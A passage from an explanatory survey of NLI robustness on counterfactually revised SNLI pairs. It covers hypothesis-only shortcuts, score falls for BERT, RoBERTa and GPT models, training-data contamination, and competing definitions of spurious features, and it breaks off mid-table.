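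Feng and colleagues then looked for a natural cue of this kind in SNLI. They gave a BERT model the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so the model with the extra word solved 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only model had got wrong. One such pair had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the premise noun "camera". The model answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in SNLI's captions usually smile at them.

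RP exposes this shortcut only when the edit leaves the noun unchanged. If an edit turns the smile into tears but keeps the camera, the part of the premise the model uses stays the same, and so does its answer. The calculation for hypothesis-only models applies to any model, in the families where the edits miss the part of the premise it uses. If an edit changes that part, the model can change its answer and may be right for a poor reason.

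Editing the premise may or may not expose a model that relies on word overlap. In the family with the bearded man, neither "lying" nor "sitting" occurs in the hypothesis, so the edits don't change the overlap. A model that used only overlap would give all three pairs the same answer and get one right. In the family about two women eating, the editor copied "spaghetti" from the hypothesis into the premise. This edit both raised the overlap and created an entailment, so a model using the shortcut would get it right. Random premises are even easier for such a model, because they usually share few words with the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues therefore warn that a model that uses overlap could score almost perfectly on their test and still fail HANS.

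The second kind of edit seems to be common enough to matter. Among CF-SNLI training pairs where the premise contains more than 90% of the words in the hypothesis, Joshi and He found that entailment was the most common label in the original data and had an even larger share in the revised data. Copying a word from one sentence into the other is an easy way to make the hypothesis follow, so the editors may have unintentionally strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment.

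Joshi and He found the same for negation. Hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions even more often in the revised data than in the originals. The increase must come from RH, where editors wrote new negations to produce contradictions. RP cannot have caused it, because it gives each original hypothesis the two labels it did not have.

### Can a model recognize the revised pairs?

A model that could recognize revised premises might get around the test. It could follow the cues in the hypothesis when the premise looks original and avoid the label they suggest when the premise looks edited. If a model that scores 69% on the originals recognized every revised premise and chose at random between the two labels that the hypothesis did not suggest, its RP score would rise from 15.5% to about 42%. This problem mainly concerns models trained on revised pairs, since a model trained only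 on SNLI has no such pairs to learn from.

The classifiers that Kaushik and colleagues trained could barely tell revised pairs from original ones. BERT scored about two points below the 66.7% baseline on RP and three points above it on RH. They also trained two simple classifiers. Naive Bayes, which uses word frequencies, came within 0.1 points of the baseline on both, and a support vector machine scored only 46.6% on RP and 51.0% on RH. The revised pairs are therefore unlikely to have an obvious style of their own, such as a stock phrase that editors kept adding.

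The revisions could still have a fainter style of their own. If BERT's RH score comes from the 400 test originals and their 800 revisions, its standard error is about 1.4 points, and a lead of 3 points over the baseline is probably more than luck. Accuracy can also hide a real difference when one answer is twice as common as the other. A classifier that recognized 60% of the originals and 68% of the revised pairs would have partly learned to tell them apart, but its accuracy would be 65.3%, below the baseline.

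The classifiers also had to predict where a pair came from, not its label. Editors often add "sleeping" to a premise to turn a contradiction into an entailment, but SNLI's original captions also contain the word. It could therefore be a poor sign that a premise was revised and still help predict entailment within RP.

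## How far do models' scores fall on the revised pairs?

BERT, which is given both sentences, scores higher on the revised premises (RP) than a hypothesis-only model, but its score there is still more than 30 points lower than on the original pairs. In 2019 Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three sets of only original SNLI pairs and tested each version on the original pairs, RP and the revised hypotheses (RH). Scores are percentages, and falls are in percentage points.

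| Original pairs in training | Originals | RP | RH | Fall on RP | Fall on RH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| 8,300 | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 | 33.2 | 11.7 |
| 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 36.1 | 16.1 |

When trained on the smallest training set, BERT scored only five points higher on RP than the 34.6% it would have got by always choosing the most common label. But it must have used the premise to some extent, because a model that ignored the premise and still got 72.2% of the originals right would have scored about 14% on RP.

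*Relation-based Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Contrastive Learning for Robustifying Natural Language Inference* (Yang, Hwang and So, 2024) gives an example of the mistakes that lead to such scores. The premise "A man in a boom lift bucket welds" entails the hypothesis "A man is working." Changing "man" in the premise to "person" makes the pair neutral, and changing it to "woman" makes it a contradiction, if both sentences describe the same worker. A classifier trained on the original data labelled all three pairs as entailment.

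Scores fall less than half as much on RH as on RP. This is probably partly because edited hypotheses contain cues of their own, since even a hypothesis-only model reached 53.2% on RH.

BERT also did much better on the revised film reviews. After training on 1,700 original reviews, it scored 87.4% on originals and 82.2% on revised ones. A Bi-LSTM fell from 79.3% to 55.7%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining had included a great deal of text in which the spurious patterns of film reviews did not hold. The same pretraining did not prevent its score from falling on RP. An edited review usually contains several new words of praise or criticism, which mean much the same in any context, whereas "woman" in a premise matters only because the hypothesis mentions a man.

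As with the hypothesis-only models, the scores on originals probably come from the full SNLI test set rather than the 400 originals that were revised to make RP and RH, so each fall is measured against a slightly different set of originals. This hardly matters for falls of over 30 points, because Yang and colleagues scored their models on both sets and the results differed by less than two points.

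### What more ordinary data repairs

As the training set grew 300-fold from smallest to largest, BERT gained 18 points on the originals and about 15 on both RP and RH. Its errors fell by about two thirds on the originals, by over a third on RH and by only a quarter on RP. More SNLI data therefore helps on every kind of pair, but most on pairs like those in the training set.

Scores on RP rose by about six points for each tenfold increase in data. If that rate continued, BERT would need roughly half a trillion pairs to reach 90%.

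The fall on RP grew from 32.5 to 36.1 points, which might suggest that BERT became less sensitive to premise edits as it saw more data. But a model that gets more originals right also has more to lose. To put the scores on a common scale, suppose that a model ignores the edits in a share *m* of the families and gives all three pairs the same answer. In the other families, it is as accurate on the revisions as on the originals. If *p* is its accuracy on the originals in both groups and *r* its accuracy on RP, then

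*r* = (1 − *m*) · *p* + *m* · (1 − *p*)/2

and therefore

*m* = 2(*p* − *r*)/(3*p* − 1)

For the three versions of BERT, *m* is 56%, 50% and 42%. On this measure, more data made BERT respond correctly to more of the edits, though the improvement was slow. The formula only rescales the scores. BERT may also have changed its answer but picked the wrong new label, and the real families surely don't divide so neatly into two groups.

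### Better pretraining and larger models

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on the small set of originals. Their results are in the second and third rows below, alongside two of Kaushik and colleagues' results for BERT.

| Model | Original pairs in training | Originals | RP | RH | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues | About 1,670 | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 | 56 |
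| BERT, Yang and colleagues | About 1,670 | 75.5 | 41.8 | 64.5 | 53 |
| RoBERTa, Yang and colleagues | About 1,670 | 81.4 | 51.5 | 68.2 | 41 |
| BERT, Kaushik and colleagues | 500,000 | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 42 |

RoBERTa came within three points of the best BERT model on RP, although it was trained on only 1/300 as many labelled pairs. Its *m* was also about the same. On the originals, BERT with the full training set was nine points ahead. RoBERTa's longer pretraining on more text therefore raised accuracy on edited premises nearly as much as 300 times more SNLI data did for BERT, but raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs much less. A plausible explanation is that a good part of what BERT learned from the extra pairs was specific to SNLI, including the habits of its writers.

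The BERT models in the first two rows have the same design and training pairs, yet their scores differ by two to five points. Differences of that size between papers therefore mean little, even before accounting for sampling error.

Yang and colleagues also tested these models on MNLI. On the part of MNLI with the same kinds of text as its training data, RoBERTa scored 58.5% and BERT scored 52.1%. Both scored higher there than on RP, so a small change to a familiar kind of caption was harder for these models than a different kind of text.

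The revised pairs were still difficult for fine-tuned models in 2023, but much less so than they had been for BERT. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023), Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion weights, the adjustable numbers in a network. Among the models that scored at least 85% on ordinary test data from the dataset they were fine-tuned on, the best reached 82.9% on the revised SNLI pairs, 9.2 points below its score on ordinary pairs. BERT trained on the full training set had averaged 64.3% on RP and RH, 26 points below its score on the originals.

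Gupta and colleagues report one score for the revised pairs, without separating revised premises (RP) from revised hypotheses (RH). If the scores on the two were 20 points apart, as they were for BERT, the best model would have scored about 73% on RP. They also don't specify whether the test included the original pairs. If it did, the average on the revised pairs alone would be about 81%, only slightly lower than the reported score.

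Scores on other datasets help show how hard the revised pairs are. On the revised film reviews, the best model scored 94.5%, only 2.1 points below its ordinary score. On a similarly edited version of BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the best score was 78.1%, a fall of 11.1 points. On the hard part of SNLI, the pairs that fastText mislabelled without seeing the premise, the best score was 85.5%, compared with 72.7% for the leading model of 2018.

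The choice of training data also mattered. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, a Google model with about 11 billion weights, on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. Its score did not fall sharply on the revised pairs. But it scored only 78.3% on WANLI's own test set, and staying close to that figure is easier than staying close to 92%, so the smaller fall may reflect lower initial accuracy rather than better handling of the edits.

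### What did GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 score?

Researchers can test general-purpose language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without fine-tuning them. These models follow written instructions, so a researcher can describe the task in a prompt and ask for a label. Worked examples in the prompt are called demonstrations, and a test without them is called zero-shot.

In *DecodingTrust*, a broad study of how far GPT models can be trusted, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on SNLI-CAD, a task that uses the CF-SNLI data. They report zero-shot accuracies of 74% and 75% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4. These are probably scores on the original pairs, so they may not show an advance over BERT's 54.3% on RP.

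Language models sometimes repeat text from their prompt, so Wang and colleagues tested whether a model would copy the label of a demonstration (an example in the prompt) that was nearly identical to the test input. They paired each test input with its counterfactual, once using a revised premise (RP) and once using a revised hypothesis (RH). They don't specify whether the original was the test input and the revision the demonstration, or the reverse.

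The number of prompts is one clue. A table of costs lists 4,800 prompts for the zero-shot condition and the condition with only a counterfactual, apparently 4,800 for each. Four grammar tasks in the same experiment had 1,000 test sentences each, which leaves 800 prompts for CF-SNLI, or 400 for each half. That matches the 400 test originals in CF-SNLI, but RP and RH have 800 test pairs each.

The scores also suggest that both conditions used the same 400 originals. GPT-3.5 had almost the same zero-shot accuracy in the RP and RH conditions, and GPT-4 had exactly the same. By contrast, the BERT and RoBERTa models trained on originals all scored between 17 and 23 points lower on RP than on RH. Wang and colleagues could instead have tested one revision from each family, and the two halves could have been equally hard for both GPT models, but that would be quite a coincidence.

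If the test inputs were originals, the scores should be compared with BERT's on originals. In that case, GPT-4 without any examples was about as accurate as BERT trained on 500,000, and GPT-3.5 fell between BERT trained on 1,670 pairs and BERT trained on 8,300. This is impressive for GPT-4, but it doesn't show how much either GPT model would lose on revised pairs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can behave identically on a test and work very differently inside. BERT scored 90% on the originals and 54% on RP, and nothing in *DecodingTrust* shows whether GPT-4, also at 90%, would fall as far.

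The models had to answer "yes", "maybe" or "no", so chance is one third, as it was for BERT. But the prompt asked whether the premise entails the hypothesis, and "no" is a literally correct answer to that question for a neutral pair as well as for a contradiction. GPT-3.5 may have lost some points because of this wording rather than faulty inference.

Wang and colleagues then added demonstrations:

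| Model and source of the counterfactual | No demonstration | Counterfactual only | 16 random examples | 16 random examples and counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, RP | 74 | 90 | 83 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5, RH | 75 | 88 | 84 | 88 |
| GPT-4, RP | 90 | 89 | 91 | 91 |
| GPT-4, RH | 90 | 90 | 92 | 92 |

The counterfactual always has a different label from the test input, so a model that copied the counterfactual's label would score zero. Neither model did this. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, and GPT-3.5's rose by 16 points with a counterfactual from RP and 13 points with one from RH.

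Wang and colleagues conclude that the models can benefit from counterfactual demonstrations, but part of the benefit may come from a hint. The demonstration is a near copy of the test pair with a different label, so a model could rule out that label and choose between the other two. The demonstration also shows how to use the answers, which would help a model that had been using "no" incorrectly. Sixteen random examples, which can give no such hint about the test pair, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by nine points. The 90% with a counterfactual therefore doesn't measure how well GPT-3.5 could do on an ordinary pair without a demonstration.

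*DecodingTrust* contains some evidence on a shortcut, from pairs in HANS. Without demonstrations, the early 2023 version of GPT-4 labelled all the pairs with passive verbs correctly. On pairs such as the premise "The lawyers believed that the tourists shouted" and the hypothesis "The tourists shouted", it scored 58%, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs differed by 84 points. It got practically all of one group right and about 16% of the other, so it gave nearly every pair of this form the same label.

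### Scores of current models

Nobody appears to have published separate RP and RH scores for a current general-purpose model. NLI tests in general lost popularity as these models became dominant. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in Inference* that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper reported an NLI score.

They ran such tests themselves on six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion weights. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. On SNLI, MNLI and HANS, all six did poorly without examples in the prompt. One example improved their accuracy considerably, and the gains levelled off at around ten. A zero-shot score on CF-SNLI could therefore be low because a model has not learned the format, so a fair test would include a few examples.

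With demonstrations, the best models reached 80% to 90% on some of the benchmarks, and many of their remaining errors were debatable. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI pairs that the largest Llama model had supposedly mislabelled and found some ambiguity in every one. They also used ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled each pair. The most popular label differed from the official one for 25% of its SNLI pairs, which are harder than average. If the revised pairs contain similar cases, even an excellent model will score below 100%.

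The closest recent results come from small models tested on artificial sentences. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) describes a test in which each model answered 42,000 zero-shot prompts about controlled NLI examples. Some edits reversed the correct answer by adding or removing a negation, and others changed only irrelevant parts of the sentences. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 handled the task reliably. OLMo 3 and Granite solved only parts of it, and Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave nearly every input the same label.

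On CF-SNLI, a model that always answers "entailment" scores about one third on the originals, RP and RH, so its accuracy does not fall. The fall is therefore informative only for a model that does well on the originals.

Other recent work uses language models to write label-changing edits instead of testing them on human edits. In *iFlip* (2026), three models with 7 to 70 billion weights rewrite SNLI pairs until the label changes. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit pairs from e-SNLI (SNLI with human explanations) to show what would have changed their own answers. Neither experiment measures accuracy on RP or RH, though a model that can write such edits well should also be able to label them.

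Today's strongest models would probably do well on both halves. GPT-4 was already about as accurate on ordinary SNLI pairs as a model trained on half a million of them, and the models that followed are far more capable. Most CF-SNLI edits require only everyday knowledge, such as knowing that a person reading about scissors is not using them. A single run with 2,000 short prompts would be enough to check this prediction.

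### Could the revised pairs be in the training data?

CF-SNLI has been public since 2019, and copies on GitHub and Hugging Face include the labels. Any model trained since then on large amounts of web text may have had the test pairs and their answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. This was not a concern for BERT, because its pretraining ended in 2018, before the revisions existed.

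If a model has memorized the labels of a share *c* of the revised test pairs and would get a share *a* of the others right, its score is

*c* + (1 − *c*) · *a*

A model with a true accuracy of 80% that had memorized a quarter of the pairs would score 85%. Memorization would also shrink the difference between RP and RH, because it helps equally with easy and hard pairs.

Memorizing SNLI could have the opposite effect. SNLI has been public since 2015, and a model is more likely to have seen an original pair than its revisions. If the model treats a revised pair as the original, it gives the original label, which is always wrong for the revision. Its score on the originals would then be too high and its score on the revisions too low, so the fall would exaggerate its difficulty with the edits. A large fall therefore doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the data.

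Developers also train models on NLI data deliberately. Collections of instructions and answers used to train models to follow prompts often include standard language datasets. Gupta and colleagues mention two such collections, and chose Mistral-7B for their tests with demonstrations because, according to its developers, its instruction data did not contain these datasets. A model trained on SNLI in this way has had training on the task even if the test prompt contains no examples.

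The best available evidence on SNLI suggests that accidental contamination had little effect. Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, with 8 and 70 billion weights, so that they could search the training text. They measured how much of each test example lay in sequences of eight words or word pieces that also occurred in that text, and compared accuracy on the full test set with accuracy on the examples with little or no overlap. Large parts of SNLI counted as contaminated under a strict threshold, but accuracy was practically the same with and without them. Madaan and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from the premises, which were public captions before they became part of SNLI and do not reveal the labels on their own.

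The smaller model did no better than chance on SNLI, so contamination had clearly not helped it, but a model that has barely learned the task is a poor test of whether contamination raises scores. Many hypotheses are also shorter than eight words, so the method mostly detects premises and could miss a hypothesis memorized with its label. Madaan and colleagues did not test CF-SNLI. Its revised premises are not public captions, so a match with one would be much stronger evidence that a model had seen the dataset itself.

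Translating the revised pairs into other languages partly avoids the problem, because a model can no longer recognize the exact English sentences. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* did this with Llama 3.3 70B. But translation can obscure a small edit, for example when a language uses one word for two that the editor had distinguished, and the label may then be wrong.

A cleaner check would use new revisions of the same 400 originals, written by people and kept private. If a model scored 85% on the public revisions and 80% on equally difficult new ones, the formula would give a memorized share of 25%. At Kaushik and colleagues' rate of $0.65 per revision, 1,600 new revisions would cost $1,040 before verification.

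## Does a low score show that a model relies on a spurious cue?

A low score on revised pairs is some evidence of a shortcut, but models also make errors for other reasons. After training on half a million SNLI pairs, BERT mislabelled nearly half of the pairs with revised premises (RP). Yang and colleagues treat such results as evidence that models rely on spurious patterns. Some of these errors may instead come from labels that a careful reader would dispute, or from edits that require a difficult inference. Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" means.

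### Spurious because it is not a cause

Kaushik and colleagues point out that ordinary statistical learning does not define spurious patterns. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, and in SNLI the word "nobody" predicts contradiction very well. They therefore took their definition from causal inference. An association between a feature and a label is spurious if it arises because a third factor influences both (confounding), but not if the feature affects the label, directly or through intermediate steps.

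To apply the definition, one imagines changing the feature and asks whether the old label still fits. Many photographs of seagulls show a beach, but the label "seagull" would still be correct if the background were a car park. In film reviews, the word "horror" is associated with negative opinions, but rave reviews of horror films contain it too.

It is less obvious why a model would use such a feature when the real cause is also in the text. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an answer in the form of a small linear model:

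z = u₀

x₁ = b·z + u₁

x₂ = c·z + u₂

y = a·x₁ + u₃

*y* is the label, *x₁* is a feature that causes it, and *x₂* is a feature that does not. The hidden factor *z* influences both features, which makes *x₂* correlate with *y*. The *u* terms are independent random noise. A least-squares regression finds the weights on *x₁* and *x₂* that best predict *y*.

Suppose that *a*, *b*, *c* and all the noise variances are 1. Each feature then has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with *y* is 2 for *x₁* and 1 for *x₂*, so the weights are

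w₁ = (2·2 − 1·1)/(2·2 − 1·1) = 1

w₂ = (2·1 − 1·2)/(2·2 − 1·1) = 0

The regression ignores the non-causal feature, although it correlates with the label. Now suppose that the regression receives only a noisy measurement of *x₁*, with a noise variance of 1. The variance of the measured feature rises from 2 to 3, and nothing else changes:

w₁ = (2·2 − 1·1)/(3·2 − 1·1) = 0.6

w₂ = (3·1 − 1·2)/(3·2 − 1·1) = 0.2

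More noise shifts the balance further:

| Noise variance on the causal feature | Weight on the causal feature | Weight on the non-causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Without limit | 0 | 0.5 |

A language model receives the exact words, so its input has no literal measurement noise. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that the imperfect representations a network learns from limited data have a similar effect. On this account, a model relies on cues in the hypothesis because it represents the relation between the two sentences poorly. They describe the analysis as speculative, and sentences are far more complex than the four linear equations it uses.

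Even so, the equations show why a failure on edited pairs is hard to interpret. An editor who raises *x₁* by 1 and leaves *x₂* alone raises *y* by 1, but the regression with noise raises its prediction by only 0.6. In this example, most of the 0.4 shortfall comes from poor reading, and the shortcut adds only a little. If *x₂* had no connection to *x₁* (*c* = 0), the weight on *x₁* would be 2/3, and the prediction would still fall short by 0.33.

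The equations also assume that the text causes the label. That holds when a reader labels a finished pair, but SNLI's writers received the label first and wrote a hypothesis to fit. When Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues reverse the direction, so that the label causes the text, the non-causal feature gets some weight even without measurement noise. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, find that the direction also determines which training methods can remove a model's dependence on such a feature. Their goal is a model whose predictions stay the same when someone changes a part of the input that should not matter, though an analyst still has to decide which parts those are.

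### Spurious because it is a single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) hold a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They argue that understanding language means combining words, so no word should predict the label by itself. They define a competency problem as a task in which all labels are equally likely given any single feature, and they count any departure from this in the data as spurious, wherever it comes from.

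They apply the rule even to "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually signals praise, and they accept that a system built only to sort reviews may use it. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a model should not be able to score well on a test of understanding by reacting to the word alone.

To explain how such departures arise, Gardner and colleagues imagine a writer who draws sentences from an unbiased pool. Whenever a certain word turns up with a label that seems wrong for it, the writer discards the sentence with probability *r* and draws again. With two labels, the share of the word's sentences that carry the favoured label is

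1/(2 − r)

This is one half when *r* is 0 and rises to 1 when *r* is 1. With three labels, the same reasoning gives 1/(3 − 2r). In SNLI's training data, 86% of the hypotheses with "is sleeping" are contradictions, as would be expected if a writer discarded about 92% of the entailed and neutral ones. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the resulting data look similar, not that anyone writes this way.

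Their test for a biased word compares its most favoured label with the share expected by chance. For SNLI that share is 1/3, so a word that occurs *n* times and has the label in a share *p* of those cases gets the score

z = (p − 1/3)/√((1/3)·(2/3)/n)

Because they tested about 28,000 words, they used a strict correction to keep chance findings out (a significance level of 0.01 divided by the number of words). That puts the threshold for *z* at about 4.96, from which the necessary shares follow:

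| Occurrences of the word | Share with one label needed to count as biased |
|---|---|
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

A very common word therefore counts as biased even if barely more than a third of its examples have the same label. Gardner and colleagues found far more biased words in SNLI than had been found with pointwise mutual information, because that measure ignores how often a word occurs. The words with the strongest evidence of bias toward the neutral label are "for" and "to", which fits the writers' habit of inventing purposes. "There" has the strongest evidence of bias toward entailment.

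A word can be biased in the data without affecting a model, so Gardner and colleagues also tested ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on one-word inputs after training it on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The predicted probability of the label was higher for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had learned the pattern, though they concede that a one-word input is very unnatural and that the same word may matter less in a full sentence.

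The number of biased words also depends on the size of the dataset. In the same test on a random 24% of SNLI, many fewer words crossed the threshold, although the writers' habits were the same.

### What about "not"?

The two definitions differ on whether negation is spurious. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) give the example of a premise about a differential that compounds to a hefty sum, paired with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". The hypothesis contradicts the premise, and a reader needs the word "not" to see this. On the causal view, the word is therefore part of the reason for the label, but Gardner and colleagues would consider its correlation with contradiction as spurious as any other.

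Joshi and colleagues distinguish whether a feature is necessary for a label from whether it is sufficient, a difference that the word "spurious" obscures. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature with something else that fits the context would change the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would change that label to the one in question. "Not" is often necessary for a contradiction but rarely sufficient, while a director's name in a film review is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for the review's label.

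Word overlap, like "not", can be relevant to the correct label without determining it. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", lowers the overlap and removes the entailment. But HANS shows that high overlap does not guarantee entailment.

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this makes nearly every feature in language somewhat spurious, which brings their view close to that of Gardner and colleagues. In practice, though, they want a model to ignore the director's name but to use "not" together with the rest of the pair.

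Neither definition implies the other, as Eisenstein (2022) shows in *Informativeness and Invariance* with an invented set of restaurant reviews. Suppose that 75% of the reviews that mention pizza are positive because the reviewers like pizza. The word is informative about the label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a given review does not change the opinion it expresses. Conversely, if sentences with and without negation are equally common among positive and negative reviews, negation carries no information about the label, but adding "not" to a review still reverses its meaning.

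CF-SNLI contains a real example of the second case. The originals and RP together contain each hypothesis once with each label, so the word "not" in a hypothesis does not help predict the label in this combined set. Deleting "not" would still change many of the labels.

| Cue | Does it predict a label on its own? | Can changing it change the label? | Who would call the correlation spurious? |
|---|---|---|---|
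| "!!" that Joshi and colleagues added mostly to neutral hypotheses | Yes | No | Both sides |
| "Not" in SNLI's hypotheses | Yes | Yes | Gardner and colleagues; the causal view only in part |
| "Not" in the hypotheses of the originals and RP | No | Yes | Neither side |

The qualifier "in part" is needed because two processes link "not" to contradiction in SNLI. The word changes what a sentence claims, and the writers also used it when they needed a false caption. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 survey, notes that the correlation is absent from text people write under more natural conditions. Eisenstein concludes that no formal criterion can replace knowledge of the task in deciding which correlations are dangerous.

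The dispute matters less for a test like RP than for cleaning a dataset. Both sides consider it a fault when a model ignores the premise and answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not".

### Labels that a careful reader would dispute

An edit that changes the label tests whether a model is sensitive to the features that determine the label. A model that relies only on spurious features must fail such a test, because those features are the same before and after the edit. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* states this implication correctly, but failing the test does not prove that a model relies only on spurious features, since a model can also fail because the official label is questionable.

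In one of their examples, Kaushik and colleagues label the premise "A woman is reading something about scissors" as contradicting "A woman uses a tool", but she could be underlining a sentence with a pencil as she reads. The label makes sense if the premise describes everything of note that she is doing, but a reader who takes the premise literally would choose neutral. In another example, they label a premise about a man walking away from his friend as contradicting "The man was walking to meet a friend", though he may be on his way to meet a different friend.

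Other labels depend on who the sentences are about. Elazar and colleagues inferred from SNLI's labels that a reader must treat two mentions as the same person whenever that is reasonably possible. CF-SNLI's instructions never mention this rule. It decides one label in the family about a welder in a boom lift, whose hypothesis is "A man is working":

| Who welds in the premise | Official label | Label if the sentences may describe different people | Answer of the classifier that Yang and colleagues describe |
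|---|---|---|---|
| A man | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |
| A person | Neutral | Neutral | Entailment |
| A woman | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |

A model that answered "neutral" to the last pair would lose a point for a defensible reading. This is more likely to happen to a general-purpose model that answers from a prompt than to one that has learned the convention from thousands of SNLI pairs. But the classifier's answer in the table is wrong whether or not the sentences describe the same person, because a woman welding does not show that a man is working.

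Its wrong answers also repeat the original label, as they would if the model had missed the edit. Likewise, in the scissors pair, "neutral" suggests that the model read the sentences literally, while "entailment" suggests that it still connects scissors with tools. Accuracy counts both answers as equally wrong. It would be useful to also report the share of a model's errors that repeat the original label, which would be about half if the model chose between the two wrong labels at random. Kaushik and colleagues report only accuracy, so readers can't calculate this share from their tables.

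No one appears to have published a measure of how well people agree on CF-SNLI's labels. The closest figure comes from the 300 SNLI pairs whose premises Srikanth and Rudinger edited. One of them made the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the original or the intended label. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78. Kappa is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The intended labels were evenly divided, so chance agreement was one third, and the raw agreement was

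1/3 + 0.78·(2/3) ≈ 0.85

Two researchers who knew the task well thus disagreed on about 15% of the pairs. One of their published examples shows how easily people can disagree. The edited premise has a girl enjoying food at her favourite restaurant, and the hypothesis "A girl debates eating at a certain restaurant" is supposed to contradict it, but both could be true if she is thinking about a different restaurant.

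If CF-SNLI's labels were equally open to dispute, and BERT got every disputed pair wrong, disputed labels would account for 15 of the roughly 46 points it lost on RP, leaving about 31. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because crowd workers made CF-SNLI's edits and three other workers checked each new label. ChaosNLI shows that people also disagree about unedited pairs. Disputed labels therefore lower the scores on originals too, so they can explain only a small part of a drop of more than 30 points.

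### Do models ignore the premise when they could?

Srikanth and Rudinger designed their edits to answer this question. They compare a trained model to a student who learns from exercises that contain giveaways. The student has to use the giveaways when half of each exercise is covered, but may still learn to do the exercises properly when all of it is visible.

Their model was RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI. It scored 91% on ordinary test pairs, and a version that saw only hypotheses scored 70%. The full model's average of 73% on the edited pairs conceals large differences between the changes of label, with 50 pairs for each change:

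| Original label | Edited to entailment | Edited to neutral | Edited to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

They conclude that such models could ignore the premise but don't. They overlook the 42% result when they say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but a model that only followed the hypothesis would have scored close to zero in every cell.

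The row for neutral shows that cues in the hypothesis cannot explain all the failures. Srikanth and Rudinger drew the pairs for both cells in that row at random from the same pool, so the hypotheses in each cell should contain equally strong cues to neutral. But the model got 78% right when the revised premise contradicted the hypothesis and 42% when it entailed the hypothesis. With 50 pairs per cell, this 36-point gap is about four times its standard error.

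A likely reason is that the new premise must support every detail of a hypothesis to entail it, while a single conflict is enough for a contradiction. Neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to contain invented details, which makes entailment harder to establish. Some edits also require world knowledge. In one, a girl rides an ox through the Sahara, and concluding that she is in a desert requires knowing that the Sahara is one. A model without that knowledge would keep its old answer and look as if it had ignored the edit.

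Srikanth and Rudinger found clearer signs of a shortcut in the model's confidence. In a second set of edits, about whether an added sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the model was very sure of the original label on a small cluster of examples and stayed very sure of it after the edit. They attribute these cases to strong artifacts that do not depend on single words. A model should more often be unsure when an inference is merely hard.

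The 73% can also support a more negative conclusion. A RoBERTa model of the same size, trained on MNLI, changed 73.4% of its entailment and contradiction answers when Elazar and colleagues swapped in random premises. They considered this poor because the correct label had changed in all 50 swapped MNLI pairs they checked by hand. Srikanth and Rudinger asked whether the model uses the premise at all, while Elazar and colleagues asked how often it fails to.

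Elazar and colleagues also found that a model's accuracy can rise while its reliance on the premise falls. GPT-3 changed 92.9% of its answers on MNLI when the prompt contained no examples and 62.0% when it contained nine, though its ordinary accuracy rose. A higher score on familiar pairs therefore doesn't show that a model relies less on the hypothesis.

### Unfamiliar sentences

A test set that includes cases where a cue fails can also introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues demonstrated this for word overlap. They fine-tuned two models on MNLI and tested them on two sets of pairs with high overlap but no entailment, one from HANS and one from MNLI. In the MNLI pairs, more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise.

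| Model | HANS, not entailed | MNLI with high overlap, not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12.9% | 82.5% |
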